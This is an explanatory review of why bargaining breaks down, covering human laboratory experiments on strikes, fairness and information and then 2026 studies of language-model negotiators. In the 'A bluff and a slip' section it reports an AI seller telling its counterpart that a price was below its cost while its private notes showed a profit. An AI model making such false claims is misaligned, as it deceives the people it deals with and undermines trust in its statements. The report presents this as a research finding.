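To predict actual strike rates, Camerer and colleagues had to assume how the players would divide the money. In one version, the split was always equal. A player with a $6 pie then keeps $3, but if he passed it off as a $5 pie, he would give up only $2.50 and keep $3.50. He gains nothing by this if at least one in seven $5 pies ends in a strike, since 6/7 of $3.50 is $3. The same reasoning applies at each step down in pie size, so the smallest pies have the most strikes.

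In the other version, the players avoid every strike that is avoidable under the theory. The uninformed player then has to accept $2 from any pie of $4 or more.

| Pie | Strikes observed | Predicted with equal splits | Predicted with avoidable strikes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 58% | 71% | 60% |
| $2 | 52% | 57% | 40% |
| $3 | 46% | 43% | 20% |
| $4 | 31% | 29% | 0% |
| $5 | 27% | 14% | 0% |
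| $6 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 39% | 36% | 20% |

Strikes became rarer with each increase in pie size, as predicted. The equal-split version comes close to the observed strike rate for medium pies. But the observed rates fall less steeply than in either version, and players lost almost a fifth of the $6 pies to strikes, where neither version predicts any. Players failed to agree in 39 percent of bargains but lost about 32 percent of the money on offer, because they failed more often over small pies.

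The deals suggest a mixture of the two versions. For pies up to $4, about half of the deals were equal splits. For pies of $5 and $6, the uninformed player got about $2 in 31 percent of deals and half the pie in 19 percent. Practice made little difference, with deals only about 3 percentage points more common in the second half of a session.

Uninformed players who opened with higher demands earned slightly less overall. When their opening demand was $1 higher, a deal was about 5 percentage points less likely, and the deals they made brought them only 3 or 4 cents more. An average deal was worth $1.49 to them, so the lost deals cost about 7 cents a round, more than the higher payments brought in. These are correlations, because Camerer and colleagues did not assign the opening demands.

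They also tried to predict strikes from the players' behaviour. They fitted a statistical model to 34 features of the bargaining so far, such as the gap between the two positions and the time since either player had moved, and tested it on other sessions. After the first two seconds of bargaining, its predictions were about as accurate as those based on the size of the pie. A model that used both was more accurate than one that used the size of the pie alone.

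Strikes were more likely when the players' positions were far apart and the informed player was offering little. They were also more likely when both players had chosen natural splitting points, such as $2 and $3, but not the same one, so some strikes may have occurred because the players had different ideas of the obvious deal. In the equilibrium theory, the size of the pie alone determines how likely a strike is, so the players' behaviour should not have helped predict strikes once that size was known.

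Camerer and colleagues had no comparison group in which both players knew the size of the pie, so they could not tell how much of the 39 percent was due to private information. The time limit may also have contributed, because players made more than half of their deals in the last two seconds.

### Breakdown when both sides know the stakes

*Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes* (Sopher, 1990) reports an experiment without private information. Players bargained over several periods about how to divide a sum that both of them knew and that shrank until they agreed. Strikes were frequent and did not disappear over time, even though self-interested players should agree at once to avoid the loss. Sopher designed the games to test the joint-cost theory, which predicts fewer strikes when each one costs more, and found some support for it.

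Complete information doesn't always lead to strikes, however. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an earlier experiment in which Nydegger and Owen seated 30 pairs of students face to face and told them everything about the payoffs. Every pair agreed. Ten pairs split a dollar in half. Another ten divided 60 poker chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. All ten gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so both players got 40 cents.

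Two divisions of the poker chips could be considered fair, one giving each player equal chips and the other equal money. Nydegger and Owen's students all settled on equal money. The economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues studied how people bargain when they can see both standards and when they cannot.

In their games, two players divided 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a personal prize. If they failed to agree, neither could win. A self-interested player wants as many tickets as possible, so knowing the other player's prize should make no difference.

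Roth and Malouf tested this in 1979 with prizes of $1.25 and $3.75. Eight pairs knew only their own prizes and divided the tickets almost equally. Eleven pairs knew both prizes, and on average they gave the player with the smaller prize about 35 more tickets than the other player. That average lies between two ideas of fairness, an equal split of tickets and the 50-ticket difference needed to equalize expected winnings, but results varied widely from pair to pair.

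Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then separated the effects of who knew what. One player could win $20 and the other $5. If they split the lottery tickets equally, their expected winnings are $10 and $2.50. If the $5 player gets 80% of the tickets, both expect $4. The $20 player therefore does better when the tickets are split equally, and the $5 player does better when expected winnings are equal.

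Roth and Murnighan also varied whether each player knew what the opponent knew. In half the conditions, each player learned whether the opponent had seen both prizes. In the other half, each heard only that the opponent might or might not have seen them. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the percentage of bargains that failed.

| Who knew both prizes | Players knew what the other knew | Players did not know what the other knew |
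|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

Under complete information, 17 percent of bargains failed. When neither player knew the other's prize, and both were aware of this, 14 percent failed. Complete information therefore did not reduce failures, and the 3-point difference may be due to chance. Knowledge of the prizes mattered much more when the players were unsure what their opponent knew. In that case, 8 percent of bargains failed when neither player knew both prizes, 26 percent when both did, and 33 percent when only the player with the $5 prize did.

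A likely reason is that a $5 player who has seen both prizes asks for most of the tickets as a matter of fairness. The $20 player, who knows only one prize, considers an equal split of the tickets fair and cannot check the $5 player's claim. A $20 player who is also unsure whether the opponent has seen both prizes may suspect a bluff. The claim is more believable when the $20 player knows that the opponent has seen both, and only 19 percent of bargains failed in that case. According to the slides, the agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes, and common knowledge affected how often bargaining failed.

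These results do not contradict the theory that private information about the pie causes strikes, because every player knew that there were 100 tickets and that failing to agree would leave both without any chance of a prize. The size of the other player's prize mattered only for judging what was fair. But the results show how information can make agreement harder, by giving each side a different standard to insist on. Something similar could happen in wage talks if a firm opens its books and the union then demands an equal share of the profits, while the firm points to what its competitors pay.

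Malouf and Roth (1981), in *Disagreement in Bargaining*, tested an established measure of conflict of interest, meaning how opposed the players' interests are. The measure predicted how long players took to agree, but it was a poor predictor of how often they failed to agree.

Bargaining also fails without private information in some arbitration experiments. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) reviews earlier studies in which both sides had the same information about what the arbitrator might decide. The paper's theory predicts that every pair settles under these conditions. Yet in one of those studies, disputes were 12 percentage points more common under one form of arbitration than under another, so at least 12 percent of bargains must have failed under the first.

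### The same case file, read from two sides

Camerer and colleagues trace many of the failures in Roth's games to players choosing whichever standard of fairness favoured them. Psychologists call this a self-serving bias. It can also affect what people expect to happen, and it then produces the divergent forecasts that lead to trial in Priest and Klein's model.

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of students to negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a traffic accident, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Both students received the same case file, so neither had evidence that the other lacked. Before bargaining, each student privately predicted what the judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted considerably higher awards than defendants, and pairs whose predictions were further apart were more likely to fail to settle.

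The correlation between wide gaps and failed settlements could have another cause. Stubborn people, for instance, might both make extreme predictions and bargain badly. The researchers therefore had some students read the file and make their predictions before learning which side they would represent. The two sides' predictions were then much closer, and far fewer pairs failed to settle. Since only the timing had changed, the students' roles must have influenced how they read the evidence.

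Priest and Klein assumed that each side is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If roles bias the sides towards optimism, more cases go to trial than their model predicts for errors of the same size. Disclosure could not have closed the gap, because the students already shared every document.

*Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* likewise lists biased judgment alongside private information as an explanation for failed bargains. The two can occur together, because a party may judge its private information too favourably.

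### Talk, and offers that reveal something

Bargaining should be hardest when both sides have private information, the situation covered by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Kathleen Valley and colleagues studied such games in 2002. Camerer and colleagues report that in these experiments, people who talk face to face or exchange messages freely typically reach agreement more often than the theory predicts. When each side can make only one offer, failures are more common and the theory's main predictions hold surprisingly well.

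Free conversation can exceed the theorem's limit because the theorem assumes that people reveal the truth only when it benefits them. Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments*, cite related experiments in which people shared more private information than was in their own interest. If bargainers are somewhat honest and expect the same of each other, they can find deals that two purely strategic bargainers would miss.

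People reveal less when they submit sealed offers. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes how buyers persistently name less than an object is worth to them and sellers name more. Some do so even when another choice would serve them at least as well whatever the other side does.

Bargainers who can send each other messages still sometimes fail to agree. Roth's players could type anything that did not reveal who they were, and between 8 and 33 percent of their bargains failed. Nydegger and Owen's students sat at the same table and always agreed. Roth and Malouf thought anonymity and the computer terminals might explain why their results varied so much more, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

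The order of events also affects how much the parties learn. Dorobiala and colleagues had a payer bargain with a claimant who knew whether her case was strong or weak. The payer knew only that one case in three was strong. If they failed to settle, they went to arbitration, which cost each of them 75 cents.

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any award. In theory, the payer screens claimants by offering $1, which only those with weak cases should accept, so a third of cases end in a dispute.

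In final-offer arbitration, both sides submit a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. When players had to bargain before submitting their figures, disputes were 15 percentage points more common than in conventional arbitration. When they could bargain after seeing both figures, disputes were about 4 points less common than in conventional arbitration, and Dorobiala and colleagues call these two rates similar.

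The claimant's private information was the same throughout, yet dispute rates differed by up to 19 points. A submitted figure gives the payer a clue about the strength of the case, although a claimant with a weak case can bluff with a high figure. Letting the payer see the figure before the last chance to settle may therefore prevent some disputes, even if nobody has to disclose evidence.

### What unions learn from other strikes

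A union can also learn about its employer from what happens at similar companies. The economists Kuhn and Gu argued in 1999 that this should reduce strikes. If a strike at one firm shows that the industry is doing badly, the next union will ask for less. John Dunlop had argued the opposite in 1957, that unions treat earlier settlements as a target, which pushes wage demands up.

Tournadre and Villeval tested the two ideas with 68 engineering students in Lyon, who played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, a first union made one demand to a first firm. The firm knew whether it had 100 or 30 to divide, while the union knew only that there was a 70 percent chance of 100. A second union then made one demand to a second firm, which was usually in the same condition as the first.

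In theory, the first union should demand almost the full 100, because a 70 percent chance of 100 is worth more than a guaranteed 30. Three in ten first negotiations should then end in a strike. After seeing a strike, the second union should ask for only 30, so only 4 percent of second negotiations should fail.

In nine groups, the second unions saw what the first union had believed, demanded and earned. In the other eight, they saw only what it had earned.

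| What the second union saw | Strikes in first negotiation | Strikes in second negotiation | Deals at poor firms, first negotiation | Deals at poor firms, second negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, demand and earnings | 38% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| Earnings only | 43% | 38% | 8% | 19% |

The better-informed unions asked for 37 on average after a strike and 60 after an agreement. The other unions also asked for less after a strike, but the difference was smaller, 44 compared with 52. These results support Kuhn and Gu against Dunlop on most points, although the better-informed unions raised their demands after seeing an agreement.

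Strikes fell much less than predicted. With 180 negotiations of each kind, the drop from 38 to 29 percent is borderline significant even if one ignores that the same students played repeatedly. The drop from 43 to 38 percent could easily be chance. Tournadre and Villeval conclude that seeing only the other union's earnings did not significantly reduce strikes.

Fairness explains much of the shortfall. In the second negotiations, firms could have afforded the union's demand in 45 percent of the strikes in the better-informed groups and 39 percent of those in the other groups. The students playing these firms turned down money, apparently because they thought the union was asking for too large a share. Yet the unions had asked for far less than would be optimal in theory, about 55 on average in the first negotiation.

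These refusals also make strikes harder to interpret. A union that knows only that another union earned nothing cannot tell whether the firm was poor, the demand too high or the employer stubborn. After a strike at the first firm, 35 percent of unions with only this information believed that their own firm was poor, compared with 51 percent of those that also saw the first union's belief and demand. When people also refuse because they are offended, a refusal is weaker evidence that the firm is poor than screening models assume.

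### Students and small stakes

Most of these players were students bargaining over a few dollars, and people might behave differently when more is at stake. Camerer and colleagues repeated their ten-second game in Taiwan, with one session with all stakes five times as high and another for people who had already played a full session.

| Session | Bargains that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| Original American sessions | 61% |
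| Taiwan, ordinary stakes, informed players male | 62% |
| Taiwan, ordinary stakes, informed players female | 66% |
| Taiwan, stakes five times as high | 65% |
| Taiwan, experienced players | 66% |

The deal rate hardly varied, and in every version larger pies led to deals more often. This suggests the pattern isn't due to beginners' mistakes or trivial sums. But only one session had high stakes and only one had experienced players, and even at the higher stakes the largest pie was worth only about $15.

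A student who rejects an unfair offer in an experiment gives up the price of a coffee, while a striker may give up weeks of pay, so fairness might have less influence on real wage talks. It might also have more, because workers who have spent years at a company are likely to care more about how they are treated than students paired with a stranger on a screen.

Most laboratory players also bargain only for themselves, whereas a union leader has members to satisfy and a lawyer represents a client. The Mexican field experiment suggests that information given to a lawyer may not help the client. Anonymous partners who change every round have no reputation to protect, but a union and a firm will meet again when the contract expires.

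Laboratory experiments are most reliable for comparing conditions that differ only in what the players know or when they learn it. The failure rates themselves depend heavily on the rules. In the ten-second game, 39 percent of bargains failed, while strikes occurred in 15 percent of the American wage negotiations that Tracy studied. Unions and firms have weeks to talk and can keep working under the old contract, while the players had ten seconds and could not use words, so the difference doesn't show that students are worse negotiators than unions.

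## Experiments in which language models bargain

Language models can replace the students in these experiments. A program passes offers and messages between two models, each with its own instructions and payoffs, so researchers can repeat the same bargain and change only what the negotiators know. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In most of their runs, copies of the same model bargained with each other.

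The experiments used three settings. In one, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of a single item. In another, two agents swap goods they value differently. In the third, three buyers and three sellers submit sealed prices to an auction. The table shows what each agent knew besides its own values or costs.

| Setting | Least information | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
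| Haggling | The range both sides' limits come from, 20 to 100 | Also that a worthwhile deal exists | Also the other side's exact limit |
| Swapping | What the other agent owns | Also which goods it values more | Also its exact values |
| Auction | Who is taking part | Also the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost | Also every exact value and cost |

In every setting, the instructions were to maximise the agent's own payoff.

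### More deals, divided less evenly

For the haggling game, Erdogan and colleagues chose 15 pairs of costs and values that always left room for a deal. The agents could exchange a total of two, four or six messages, and the last could only accept or refuse. They used each pair twice at each message limit, once with the seller opening and once with the buyer, so each model played 30 games per limit at each level of information.

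If the seller's cost is *c*, the buyer's value is *v* and they agree on price *p*, the evenness of the deal is

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)².

This score is 1 for an equal split and 0 if one side gets everything. A 70–30 split scores 0.84, and a 94–6 split about 0.23. The table shows the two clearest cases in which full information made deals more common and less even.

| Model | Deals, partial information | Deals, full information | Evenness, partial information | Evenness, full information |
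|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | 70% | 93.3% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.17 |

Erdogan and colleagues also report a combined score that counts a failed bargain as zero. For GPT-5.1, the table's figures imply that this score fell from about 0.59 to 0.22. Someone who looked only at this score would conclude that full information made bargaining worse, although far fewer bargains failed.

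Simple theory predicts this pattern when only one side can make an offer. Suppose a seller with a cost of 35 makes the only offer and knows that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere up to 100. The seller's best price is 67.5, halfway between 35 and 100. Half of the buyers who could have made a worthwhile deal then refuse, and the seller's share of the gains averages 69 percent across the deals that are made. A seller who knows the buyer's value asks for a price just below it. Every self-interested buyer accepts, so no bargain fails and the seller gets almost all of the gains.

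GPT-5.1 came close to both divisions in its two-message bargains. When the seller opened, it got 68.8 percent of the gains with partial information and 97.3 percent with full information. (The first match is partly luck, because Erdogan and colleagues selected equal numbers of small, medium and large gains.)

In this example, the assurance that a deal exists doesn't change the seller's best price, because the seller would not have sold to a buyer with a value below 35 anyway. This kind of partial information is less useful to the side making the offer than it seems.

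Such uneven deals require a responder that will accept very little. Students in the Lyon experiment often refused demands that their firms could have afforded. Grok 4.7, however, reached a deal in all 30 of its six-message bargains with full information, even though sellers took 98.7 percent of the gains when they moved first.

Most models divided the gains more evenly when they had time for counteroffers. With full information, the evenness of GPT-6 Sol's deals rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six, and that of Claude Opus 5.5's deals rose from 0.24 to 0.92. Full information therefore does not always lead to very uneven deals. With six messages, it also improved the combined score for seven of the ten models.

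GPT-5.1 benefited less from the extra messages, partly because it often kept bargaining until the end. With six messages, the side that opens makes its last offer in the fifth, and the other side can then only accept or refuse, so waiting until then restores the advantage of being the only side to make an offer. Under full information, 17 of GPT-5.1's 30 bargains reached the fifth message, and in 13 of them the last offer demanded more than the one before. Under partial information, only 5 reached it, and the demand rose in 2 of those. Erdogan and colleagues caution that information also affects which bargains are still unsettled by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline.

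Full information helped most when there was little to gain from a deal. In further tests, the researchers paired four models with each other. When the possible gain was 15 or less, full information raised the combined score for every pair, by between 0.08 and 0.78. When the gain was above 35, it lowered the score for the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 and raised it slightly for the others. An uninformed offer can easily miss a narrow range of acceptable prices. It is less likely to miss a wide range, but the two sides then have more to fight over.

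### Why full information stopped trades in the auction

In the auction, each of the six agents names one price at the same time as the others and cannot revise it. The program pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

Compared with partial information, full information lowered the gains from trade for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table gives the share of the possible gains that some of the other nine achieved.

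| Model | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auction almost always paired the right buyers with the right sellers. If every worthwhile pair had traded, every model would have achieved more than 99 percent of the gains at either level of information. Trades failed because buyers bid less than sellers asked. With exact numbers, sellers set prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine.

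Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 40. If each knows only their own number, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask for 50, since a more aggressive offer risks losing the deal, and they trade at 60. If both know both numbers, the buyer might bid 45, since the seller would profit from any price above 40, and the seller might ask for 75, since the buyer would profit from any price below 80. Each price would be acceptable to the other side if it had a chance to respond, but neither does, so they lose the 40 they could have shared.

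In game theory, this can happen even when both sides have exact knowledge. If both sides name the same price, anywhere from 40 to 80, neither can do better by changing its own. But it is also an equilibrium for the buyer to bid 40 and the seller to ask for 80, in which case they don't trade. The agents know all the payoffs but still have to guess which price the other will name. Some of the strike models with complete information have the same difficulty, because they also have several equilibria.

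The losses were largest in the markets with the most to divide. Erdogan and colleagues grouped the markets by the gain from the least valuable worthwhile trade. Nine models completed fewer trades with full information when that gain was between 35 and 50. When it was between 2 and 8, several completed more, probably because two prices in such a narrow range cannot be far apart.

When different models took part in the same auction, full information lowered the gains for all six combinations of models, by 5 to 15 percentage points. The effect therefore doesn't depend on copies of one model raising their demands in the same way.

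In the haggling game, a demanding offer can still end in a deal because the other side can accept it, whereas in the auction no trade happens if both sides make demanding offers. So whether full information prevents breakdown depends partly on whether one side can respond to the other's price.

### Swaps that are smaller than they could be

Agents can also lose gains without breaking off negotiations. In one swapping game that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 50 percent of the possible gains with the least information, 100 percent with partial information and 75 percent with full information.

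The following values would produce these results. Agent A has two units of X to offer, which it values at 30 each, and it values Y at 70. Agent B has two units of Y to offer, which it values at 20 each, and it values X at 80.

| Swap | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X for one Y | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Two X for two Y | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| One X for two Y | 110 | 40 | 150 |

The last swap is best for A but worse for A and B combined. A can be sure B gains from it only if A knows B's exact values. For example, if B valued X at 60 and Y at 40, B would still prefer X but would lose 20 from this swap.

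Across 90 such markets, full information reduced GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 97.7 to 90.8 percent but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6 percent. GPT-6 Sol already found good swaps with partial information, so knowing exact values mostly helped it claim more, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 had more to gain from finding better swaps. With ten kinds of goods, where good swaps are harder to find, nine of the ten models did better with full information.

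Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator, a third copy of the model that was told to maximise the total gain and proposed a swap that both agents had to approve. When the mediator saw the exact values, the results were close to the maximum. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, all four models in this test did better with partial information. The mediator's goal also differed from the agents' goals, so the improvement wasn't due only to who held the information.

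### A bluff and a slip

Two of the conversations that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce show how deals failed when one side could not see the other's limit.

In the first, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4, and GPT-5.1, the buyer, valued the item at 26.6. GPT-5.1 offered 25. The seller wrote in its private notes that this would bring a profit of 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer then wrote in its own notes that the seller's cost was "somewhat above 25", and made a last offer of 26. That would have given the seller a profit of 3.6, but it refused, again claiming that the price was below its cost, and both got nothing.

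The false claim fits the theory of private information, in which each side has reason to misrepresent its limit. The refusal doesn't fit, because no further offers were possible and a self-interested seller would have dropped the bluff and accepted. Erdogan and colleagues add that the example doesn't establish an intention to deceive or show that the false claim caused the failure.

In the second conversation, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 had information showing that a deal was possible. The item cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer. The seller came down from 70 to 55, and the buyer accepted, although it had written in its notes that 55 would mean a loss and that it should refuse. The program blocked the deal, so again neither side got anything.

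Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss in 13 of its 180 bargains without exact information and in none of its 90 with exact information. In 11 of the 13, it recommended refusing in its notes. Full information may therefore prevent some breakdowns by making mistakes less likely, as well as by removing the incentive to bluff.

### What thirty bargains can show

GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70 to 93.3 percent, or from 21 deals to 28. This was one of 30 comparisons of partial with full information (ten models at three message limits), and chance alone could produce a few differences this large. Erdogan and colleagues' confidence intervals also leave out the variation in a model's responses when it receives the same prompt again.

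All the main runs used a low reasoning-effort setting, which limits how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More reasoning might prevent the slips or the incompatible prices in the auction.

The haggling game also included only cases in which a deal was possible at a price between the two limits, so it could not test whether models walk away when no worthwhile deal exists.

In the haggling prompt, each agent received both numbers but was not told that the other agent had them too, so the agents lacked complete information. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, students who had seen both prizes failed to agree more often if they were unsure what their opponent had seen. In the auction prompt, agents were told that everyone could see the values and costs. The auction is therefore the better test of complete information, and full information did the most damage there.

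### Nearly every deal, but late

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, kept one side's information private throughout, except in one extension that changed the uninformed side's starting odds. Their main results therefore show how language models handle one-sided private information, but not whether disclosure would help.

In their game, a supplier makes goods for 30 a unit and a retailer sells them for 60. The retailer knows whether to expect sales of about 80 units or about 40, and the supplier considers both equally likely. The two negotiate a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they don't reach a deal. Liang and Xu ran 2,160 of these negotiations in their main experiment, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with each model bargaining against itself.

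The models agreed in 98.9 percent of the negotiations, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. In that equilibrium, if the retailer makes the first offer, its offer reveals its demand and the supplier accepts immediately. If the supplier makes the first offer, a retailer with high demand accepts, while one with low demand makes a counteroffer that ends the bargaining in the second round.

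Some of the models' behaviour fits the theory. They failed to agree in 1.8 percent of negotiations when demand was low and 0.5 percent when it was high, so breakdown was again more likely when there was less to divide. Liang and Xu also classified the models' written reasoning and found that retailers with low demand were more likely to try to prove it, while those with high demand were more likely to pretend that theirs was low.

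But these attempts to signal or hide demand seem to explain only part of the delay. Retailers with high demand, who should settle in the first round, took 2.88 rounds, hardly fewer than the 3.08 taken by those with low demand. Suppliers who made the first offer usually proposed about 60 units, the average of the two demand levels, instead of terms designed to separate the two kinds of retailer. Liang and Xu interpret the extra rounds as a search by trial and error. A comparison group in which the supplier also knew the demand would show how much of the delay remains without private information.

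Each agent had a discount factor, which made a deal worth less the longer it was delayed. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in the next round is worth 90 percent of the same deal now. The table shows how much of the possible gains the models achieved, before and after discounting.

| Retailer's factor | Supplier's factor | Rounds | Gains before discounting | Gains after discounting | Equilibrium after discounting |
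|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 95.2% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 96.1% | 63.8% | 96.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 95.0% | 61.2% | 95.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 95.5% | 65.3% | 96.7% |

Delay therefore wasted between 21 and 34 percent of the possible gains, while failed negotiations wasted only 1.1 percent. On these assumptions, a researcher who counted only failures would miss most of the loss.

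### Patience in the prompt and patience in fact

The loss from delay depends entirely on the discount factors, which Liang and Xu chose. They describe it as a stress test, not an estimate of what a real company would lose. If two extra rounds take 20 seconds and a company discounts the future by 10 percent a year, it loses less than a millionth of the deal's value. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, it loses 19 percent. The true loss is closer to 19 percent only if something slow happens between rounds, such as a manager having to approve each offer.

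Liang and Xu distinguish two kinds of patience. Economic patience reflects how much the principal, the company the agent bargains for, loses by waiting. Strategic patience is the discount factor in the agent's prompt, which the principal can set as it likes. For a human bargaining on their own behalf, the two are normally the same.

A principal has good reason to give its agent a higher discount factor than the principal's own. In the main experiment, the retailer's average share of the gains was 40 percent when its discount factor was 0.4 and the supplier's was 0.9, and 71 percent when the two were reversed. In equilibrium, its share would rise even more, from about 13 to 91 percent. A company that urgently needs a delivery could therefore get better terms by instructing its agent to bargain as if it could wait.

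However, this works in the experiment because both agents receive both factors as facts. A real supplier would have no reason to believe a retailer's claim to be patient, since an impatient retailer would claim the same. Patience would then be private information, and each side might have to delay agreement to prove that it was patient. Liang and Xu leave this case for later research. In their data, negotiations were longest when both sides had a factor of 0.9, and agreement was slightly less common, at 98 percent.

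Greater reasoning effort shortened negotiations in their tests of GPT-5.2, but did not change how often the agents agreed or how they divided the gains. This is some evidence that Erdogan and colleagues' low reasoning-effort setting did not distort their results, although it comes from one model in a different game.

### Agreements that should not have happened

Models can reach agreement often and still sign contracts that leave a principal worse off than a breakdown would. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the oldest and weakest model from each company accepted contracts with an expected loss for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 36.2 percent. The strongest model from each company never did this when it bargained against itself. When these three bargained with each other, 3 of 1,440 negotiations ended in such a contract,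 all with Alibaba's model as the supplier. Erica Zhang and colleagues designed another test, TERMS-Bench (2026), to assess negotiating models "beyond deal rate", in the words of its subtitle.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) included negotiations in which no deal was worth making. Agents haggled over second-hand and retail goods for up to ten rounds. Each had a private price limit and did not know whether the two limits left room for a deal, as in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Five models released in 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, each bargained as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself. All 25 combinations negotiated over the same 600 items, 400 with room for a deal and 200 without, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. No agent ever saw the other's limit, so this experiment also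 did not vary what agents knew about each other's limits.

Where a deal was possible, the agreement rate ranged from 86.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer to 98.0 percent with o3 as the buyer. The goods in this experiment were easier to trade than those in the theorem's standard example, in which even the best procedure loses about 44 percent of worthwhile trades. They were easier to trade because sellers' limits varied much less than buyers'. For an item listed at $100 on Craigslist, the seller's limit was between $30 and $45 and the buyer's between $20 and $105. At a fixed price of $45, about 89 percent of the worthwhile trades would go through without any haggling.

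The model with the highest opening demands as a seller, o3, had the highest agreement rate in both roles and took the largest share of the gains. It opened at about three times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, but it then conceded faster than they did. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and ended negotiations soonest, yet had the lowest agreement rate. Among the students Camerer and colleagues studied, by contrast, higher opening demands went with fewer deals. Bergemann and colleagues compared only five models, which differ in many ways besides their opening offers, so their results don't show that high opening demands produce deals.

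When no worthwhile deal existed, the models nearly always walked away. Buyers accepted a loss in at most 0.4 percent of these cases and sellers in at most 2.3 percent. However, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss to o3 in 11.5 percent of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 percent. The reported averages imply that neither sold at a loss to any other buyer. Pressure that leads to agreement when a deal is possible can therefore also push a weaker model into a deal it should refuse.

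### Training a model to hold out or to settle

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models first learned to imitate transcripts in which copies of another model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained with each other. They were then trained by reinforcement learning, bargaining with GPT-4.1 and receiving rewards based partly on the outcome.

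The table shows how often the larger model made a deal as a seller when a worthwhile deal was possible.

| Stage of training | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 95.5% |

After imitation training, the model took a larger share of the gains when it made a deal, but it failed to agree in more than half of the bargains. Reinforcement learning brought the agreement rate back up, but the model no longer got the larger share. The agents had the same amount of information at each stage, so the change in breakdowns came entirely from how the model bargained.

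Imitation sometimes reduced breakdowns. When the smaller model was the buyer, its agreement rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 53.5 to 69.8 percent. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this model was so weak at first that imitation mainly taught it to negotiate coherently.

Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal after reinforcement learning to the reward. A profitable deal earned an extra reward in proportion to the model's share of the gains, while neither walking away nor dealing at a loss earned any. Where no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 4 percent of cases before training, 0.25 percent after imitation and 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning. A company that trained its agent to avoid breakdowns in this way could therefore end up with more bad contracts. Bergemann and colleagues propose a penalty for deals below the model's limit, but have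 not tested it.

### Slow replies, prompts and missed trades

Some negotiations fail for technical reasons. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran a freight market in which many shippers and carriers negotiate at the same time. They mainly compared nine programs that did not use language models, but also tested nine language models under the same rules. The language model deepseek-r1:70b found a partner only 2.5 percent of the time because its replies, when run on the researchers' computer, took longer than the 90-second limit, a problem that more information about the other side would not have fixed.

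Their match rates differ from agreement rates because a matching program chooses among the agreed deals once bargaining ends, so an agent can lose its deal to a rival. One carrier program found a partner 62 percent of the time in a balanced market and 16 percent of the time when shippers were scarce. In both markets, carriers knew the route's reference price and shippers had only an estimate of it.

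Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran another competition, in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that took part in 182,812 negotiations. Liang and Xu cite it as evidence that prompts have a central influence on the results. Two groups of AI negotiators with the same model and the same information may therefore have different breakdown rates because their instructions differ.

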